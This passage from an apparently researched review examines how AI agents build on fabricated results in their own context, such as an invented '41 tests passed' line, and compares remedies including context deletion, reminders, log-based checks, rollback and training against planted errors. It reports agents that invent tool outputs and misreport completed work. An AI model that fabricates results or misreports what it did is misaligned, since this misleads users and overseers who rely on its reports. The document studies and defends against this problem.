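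Chen and colleagues also measured how often models explicitly rejected a false claim in their own reasoning when asked to review it. When the claim was also shown as a calculator's reply, this rate rose from 40.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and from 53.3% to 90.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning hardly raised the rate for the one model tested. Final answers changed little, because models often recomputed the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Tsui found a similar blind spot, in which models missed errors in their own output that they corrected in a user's message.

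This does not hold for all false results, because agents in the fault-injection studies adopted false tool results far more than 3.3% of the time. If it did, planted tool results would greatly understate how readily a model believes what it made up. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can work out 5 × 16 for itself but can learn the state of a reservation only from the airline's system. That cannot be the whole explanation, because *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* found that GPT models often adopted a corrupted result on questions they could answer without a tool.

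The instructions may also matter. Chen and colleagues normally asked the model to review its reasoning, which may have made it more cautious. When they instead told it to treat the stored memory as true and not verify it, adoption rose from 3.3% to 70%. An agent given a reservation lookup tool probably treats the tool's results as authoritative without being told to.

Other comparisons vary who supplies the false information but don't compare the model's own text with a tool result. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025), most models accepted false information more readily from the user than from the assistant's turns, though Qwen2.5-7B did the opposite. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' result, so a model's own words are not always the most persuasive.

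Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The claim was among the most persuasive when it came from a lookup tool. It influenced most models nearly as much when a user reported that the tool had returned that answer. The belief that a lookup took place may therefore matter more than where the text appears. This is worrying because made-up results also imply that a lookup took place.

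An agent that resists false results may also be slow to accept true ones. On a mix of questions that included some the models had first answered wrongly, Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still followed it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct.

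A model's own text can also come back to it as a tool result. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of Claude Opus 5, describes an agent that saves an unchecked claim to its memory store. The store later returns the claim as a tool result, with a record number and a timestamp, though nobody has checked it since. For an agent with such a memory, a planted tool result closely resembles a claim that the agent made up earlier and later retrieved.

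None of these experiments takes a result that only a tool could supply, such as the outcome of a test run, and compares how agents treat it when it appears as tool output and when it appears as the model's own text. No other published experiment appears to have done so. If the pattern Chen and colleagues found extends to such results, the fault-injection studies underestimate how readily agents rely on results they have made up. But Ye and colleagues' work on role markers suggests that any difference between the two presentations may be small.

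## What stops a made-up result from spreading?

Agents often don't repeat a tool call on their own, so developers have looked for other ways to deal with false text in the record. They can delete it, put the true value beside it, check it against a log of what the tools returned, or train the model to rely on it less. If the true value is not in the context, it still has to come from outside the model. Deleting a false claim can help even then, because once the claim that 41 tests passed is gone, the agent has a reason to run the tests.

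### Deleting the false text

Sinha and colleagues used a sliding window on the running-sum task to keep only the most recent turns in Gemma3 12B's context. The model could keep up the task for longer as the window got smaller. They attribute this to the context containing fewer of the model's own errors. But a smaller window also shortens the text, and length alone had lowered the Gemma3 models' accuracy in the injection test, so fewer errors and shorter text may both have contributed.

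The running sum suits this method unusually well because the model can write the next total from the dictionary, the new word and the last total. Sinha and colleagues point out that a fixed window only works on tasks like this, which don't require older turns. A coding agent that read a file at step 3 would no longer have its contents when editing it at step 40.

Even in the running sum, a window cannot correct a false total, because the smallest window still contains the last total. The window also deletes the earlier words, which the model would need to work out the true total. It may therefore reduce self-conditioning while making a carried error permanent.

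A restart deletes the whole conversation but keeps the task description and any changes the agent has made to its files. If the tax agent restarts after step 12, it finds a new tax function and some refund code but no record that the code has passed any tests, so it will probably run them. But it has also lost its real observations and has to use more steps to collect them again.

Developers can also restart only part of the work. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Schmid describes how Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, divides up jobs. For a self-contained job, such as searching a set of documents, a second agent starts with an empty context and receives only the instruction. It gets the full history only if the job requires it, for example to debug earlier failed attempts. A second agent that received only the instruction to run the tax program's tests would never read the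 false line, although it could still make up a result.

Deleting text also adds computing time. Model servers store intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed, and a change to the text makes the stored calculations for everything after it useless. This is partly why Manus advises against changing an agent's list of tools during a run, since the list is near the start of the context. Deleting a line from step 7 would make the server process all the later steps again.

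### What a summary keeps

Compaction deletes most of the record, but the summary may well keep the false claim. Suppose a model summarises the tax agent's first twelve steps:

| In the full record | In the summary |
|---|---|
| The edit to the tax function at step 6 | "Fixed the tax function" |
| "41 tests passed, 0 failed", with no test command before it | "All 41 tests pass" |
| The plan and the first refund code | "Refund feature in progress" |

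A good summary keeps what later steps need, such as a test result. It leaves out how the agent got the result, so an invented result looks the same as a real one.

*Key Challenges in Context Management*, a guide for developers, uses "context poisoning" to mean that a hallucination enters the context and the agent later treats it as ground truth. Summaries can prolong the problem, much as written memories carried a false claim forward in the study by Choi and colleagues.

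A program, rather than the model, could write the part of the summary that reports test results. It could copy the latest real result from the log, with the step it came from, or state that there is none. The model would still summarise its plans and reasons, which can't be checked against a log.

### Should failures stay in the record?

Some of Manus's advice seems to contradict the case for deletion. According to *Manus Context Engineering*, Manus leaves a failed action in the context with its error message so that the model becomes less inclined to try something similar, whereas developers often want to retry the action, reset the state and hide the failure. *Key Challenges in Context Management* quotes Manus's engineers: "Erasing failure removes evidence. And without evidence, the model can't adapt." The advice comes from experience with a product whose typical task takes about 50 tool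 calls, so it is hard to say how large the benefit is.

The guide presents this advice as an answer to context poisoning, but the error message from a failed action is a real observation, not a hallucination. It depends on the state of the program, so deleting it removes information the agent could use. Deleting an invented success loses no information about the program, because the invention depends only on the model's predictions. Developers can follow Manus's advice on error messages and still delete invented results, as long as they choose what to delete by where a line came from and not by whether it reports success or failure.

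In Pakhomov and colleagues' grid experiment, models did worse when the record hid a real error, which supports keeping real failures in the record. Deleting the tax agent's false test result would be safer than deleting a real failure, because that line describes no change to the files. If the agent had invented a confirmation that it had saved a file, deleting the confirmation would also make the record more accurate.

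Manus's advice still conflicts somewhat with the evidence on self-conditioning. A failed command is the model's own mistake, and a record full of mistakes may encourage more. A failed command does have an error message next to it, while nothing marked the wrong totals in the running-sum task as wrong. The message may make the model less likely to imitate the command, but it doesn't guarantee this. In the astropy run, Gemini could see its earlier indentation errors and kept making them. *Key Challenges in Context Management* also reports that the Gemini agent that played Pokémon tended to repeat past actions once its context exceeded about 100,000 tokens. A developer could shorten old failures to the command and its error message, which would keep the evidence and reduce the repetition.

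### Stating the true value again

Another approach leaves the false text alone and adds the truth. In the altered-counter experiment, a reminder before every message brought Serval's model back to the true count. He then tested reminders under more difficult conditions, with a block of irrelevant text before each message, which makes the same model lose count without anyone altering its record. Each condition had 20 runs of 200 steps:

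| Text before the messages | Runs with a counting error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and one reminder, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| Irrelevant block and a reminder before every message | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The repeated reminder read "last valid counter = N" and added about 17 tokens to a prompt of more than 6,600. Neutral text of the same length did not help, so the gain didn't come from the extra length. But the words "last valid" also identify which number is reliable, and the experiment can't distinguish the effect of this cue from the effect of the number. With 20 runs, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%.

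A single reminder often failed. Of the 15 runs that received one after an error, five never returned to the true count, one returned only briefly, and four returned but later went wrong again. Four kept the true count until the end, and the remaining run ended too soon to tell. In the five runs that never returned, the model continued from its own wrong number at the next step, even though the correct number came directly before the message. One correction may therefore not be enough when many lines in the record disagree with it.

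Adding reminders about everything may not help, because other reminders did harm. When Serval listed all the codes the model had already seen, the model recognised repeated codes better but made counting errors in all 20 runs. When he repeated the rules of the task before every message, the model gave a wrong answer about a repeated code within 25 steps in every run. He also could not rule out that the reminder of the count slightly worsened the model's performance on other parts of the task.

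The experimenters supplied the true count. In this task, a program could supply it by counting the messages, but no program can report a test result before the tests have run. A program can often report more basic facts, such as which commands have run and when a file last changed. The Pokémon agent's program supplied facts of this kind about the map.

A reminder can also repeat a made-up result if the model writes it. *Manus Context Engineering* describes an agent that keeps rewriting its to-do list so that its goals always appear near the end of the context. The list is in the same position as Serval's reminder, but its content comes from the model. If the agent wrongly marks testing as done, every rewrite puts that false claim back where it is most likely to influence the next step.

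### Asking the agent to check itself

The simplest check is to tell the model to verify its earlier results. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their last total before processing each new word, and to add up the whole history again if necessary. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks used so much text that the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. Adding up every number again at each of 100 turns takes about 5,000 additions instead of 100.

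The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved. They had shown no self-conditioning, so they had less to gain, but they also often failed at the check and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while recalculating. The task was favourable for self-checking because the context contained every number the models needed.

Kaynar and colleagues tested a safeguard that needs no recalculation, an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value that no tool had returned. The share of faulty runs with a fabricated answer, as they broadly define it, fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and correct answers hardly changed (45.6% to 44.9%). The instruction helped most when the tool had returned an explicit error. When the system denied permission to read a file, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. When the tool silently returned only part of the data, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with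 it, presumably because the agents did not detect that anything was missing.

Written reasoning provides some protection because it gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, although the agents gave as many correct answers as before.

A second model can do the checking, but it has the same difficulty if it has only the record. In an early version of their monitor, Kaynar and colleagues asked a model whether the agent's final answer was fabricated, but the model had no way to verify the facts it was judging. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

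### Checking claims against the log

A program can check where a claim came from without judging whether it is plausible. The program needs a log that keeps tool results separate from the model's text, as Codex's log does.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested checks of this kind on tasks where an agent collects figures with tools and reports a total. One check recomputes the total from the results that the tools returned in that run, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. Neither check has access to the right answer. Dubey compared them with a statistical monitor that learns from successful runs what normal steps look like and raises an alarm when a step deviates. On the same runs, the results were:

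| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputing the total and checking for required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the comparison favours the checks. He therefore applied them unchanged to 120 new runs. Recomputing alone caught 54% of the failures, both checks together caught 93%, and neither raised a false alarm on 64 successful runs.

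A minority of the failures were inventions. Recomputing caught all 36 arithmetic errors in the new runs but only 4 of 8 hallucinated answers. When Dubey provoked fabrication, his checks caught all 26 cases, but that set had only two successful runs, too few to measure false alarms. Under normal conditions, the agents hallucinated in 9 of 175 runs and invented a tool's figures in only two. He makes no claim about detecting such cases.

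False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs go wrong and a method catches 54% of them, or 27. If it had the statistical monitor's false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 166 of the 950 good runs, so six out of seven alarms would be false. Recomputing raised no false alarms in 64 runs, but that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 4.6%, or up to 43 false alarms among the 950 good runs. A developer would need a larger test before relying on the check.

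Dubey and Kaynar also differ in how strictly they compare an agent's statements with the log. Let A be the set of values that the agent asserts, O the values in the tools' outputs, and C(O) everything that simple arithmetic can derive from O. The main check in Kaynar and colleagues' monitor rejects an answer if

A ∩ O = ∅

that is, if none of its main values appears in any tool output. In another of his checks, Dubey requires

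A ⊆ C(O)

so that every sum of money the agent states must come from a tool result or from arithmetic on tool results. An answer with one real figure and three invented ones passes Kaynar's check but not necessarily Dubey's. The stricter rule can also miss inventions, because ten different numbers in the log already give up to 90 sums and differences of pairs, and an invented number may match one of them by chance. In the runs with provoked fabrication, this rule caught 6 of 11 cases where the agent had invented its inputs, and raised no false alarm on nine healthy runs.

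When a task asks for a sum, average or count, Kaynar's finished monitor uses code to recompute the answer from the rows the agent retrieved. A language model then judges only whether the answer addresses the question. The model also supervises the agent's steps after an error message appears. If the monitor rejects an answer, the agent may revise it once.

With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The supervising model was stronger than any of the agents, so some of the gain may come from its advice. Without the final language-model check, the monitor still cut fabrication to 13.4% and raised correct answers to 54.7%. One agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated less often with the monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

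Neither approach works well against plausible but wrong tool results. When a tool returned only part of the data, Kaynar's monitor lowered the fabrication rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs of this kind, because there was no error message and the agent's answer agreed with the rows it had received. A result that the agent invented without calling a tool is easier to catch, because the log contains nothing to support it.

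### From alarm to repair

An alarm helps only if the agent then does something different. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had collected facts, and let it continue from there. This deleted the wrong answer but kept the real tool results:

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to check again | 36% |
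| The name of the check that had failed | 45% |
| The details of the failure, with values | 36% |

Deleting the wrong text therefore helped less than deleting it and telling the agent what had been wrong. The agents did not need the answer itself, since the detailed messages did no better than those that only named the failed check, even though 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total. The differences among the three kinds of message may be due to chance. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the advantage of naming the check over telling the agent nothing new remained statistically significant.

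Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs, since the checks had not flagged any. But these agents mostly had the facts they needed and had combined them wrongly. When a tool itself was broken, trying again produced the same bad result. A program that rolls an agent back to an earlier step also has to restore any files the agent has changed since then. Otherwise the record no longer matches the files, which was the problem in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments. After the rollback, an agent that invented a test result needs to make a real tool call.

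### Training against planted errors

Nam and colleagues trained three small models to answer correctly despite wrong answers in their record. They used reinforcement learning and added planted mistakes to the training questions. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions without the mistakes. They trained one set of models on science questions and another on questions about what people think and feel, and then tested each on related benchmarks as well. The table shows average accuracy when the record contained three planted wrong answers:

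| Model | Questions | Ordinary training | Training with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Logical | 28.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Social | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logical | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Social | 46.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Logical | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Social | 47.3% | 65.2% |

The reported average relative gain over ordinary training is 43%, but the gains varied a lot, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the logical questions.

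Part of the improvement may come from a shortcut. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 33.8% after training with planted errors. That is close to the 33.3% it would get by ruling out the planted answer and guessing among the other three. If the planted answers were always wrong in training, a model could learn to avoid whatever answer its record contains. That habit would harm an agent, whose record contains mostly true results.

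The training also did little for the models' own errors, except in Gemma-2-2B. After three attempts at the GPQA questions, with their own earlier answers in the record, Qwen3-4B scored 54.0%, compared with 53.0% after ordinary training, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 41.9%, compared with 40.9%. Gemma-2-2B scored 34.8%, compared with 26.8%.

Other researchers train models more directly to correct themselves. According to Nam and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for improving on its own first answer, while keeping that first answer close to what the model would have written before training. The model therefore practised on its own mistakes. Klissarov and colleagues (2026) had a model learn from exchanges with a teacher model that had information the learner lacked. This is closer to an agent's situation because the correction adds new information. But an agent that works alone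 has no such teacher and has to learn to get the information from its tools.

Training for that purpose would need tasks where the agent's record contains an invented result and the reward depends on the real state of the program. An agent that built on the false result would fail, while one that called the tool could succeed. The training would also need true results, so that the agent did not learn to repeat every call.

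### The remedies applied to "41 tests passed"

The remedies would affect the tax agent's run in different ways:

| Remedy | Effect on the false result | Does it lead the agent to run the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| A window of the last ten steps | The line disappears by step 18, after the agent has written the refund code | Only if the agent decides to test again |
| A restart after step 7 | The claim disappears, but the faulty function stays | Probably |
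| A summary by the model | The claim survives as "all 41 tests pass" | Probably not |
| A repeated notice that no tests have run since the last edit | The line stays, with a contradiction beside it | Probably |
| An instruction to check its work | The agent may notice the missing command or may argue that the code looks right | Perhaps |
| A check that reported values appear in the log | The line passes if an earlier tool result contained the number 41 | Not if the line passes |
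| A check for a test run after the last edit | The program flags the line at once | Yes, if the program requires it |
| Training with planted errors | The model may rely on the line less | Not by itself |

The check on values could easily fail here. If the agent had listed the tests before it started work, the number 41 would appear in a real tool result. There would also have been no error message to make Kaynar's monitor start supervising the steps, so it would have examined only the final report at step 20, when the refund feature was already complete.

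The check has to establish when the agent ran the tests as well as whether it ran them. A run at step 2, before the agent changed the tax function, would show that the agent had used the test program but would not have tested the new code. The check also has to read the latest result, because an agent could run the tests, see three failures and still report 41 passes. It would still miss a stale test result.

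A simple rule would have the tax agent's program refuse any plan that moves on from the tax function until the log contains a test run later than the last edit. The agent would then have to run the tests at step 8, before writing any refund code, and it would learn that 38 passed and 3 failed.
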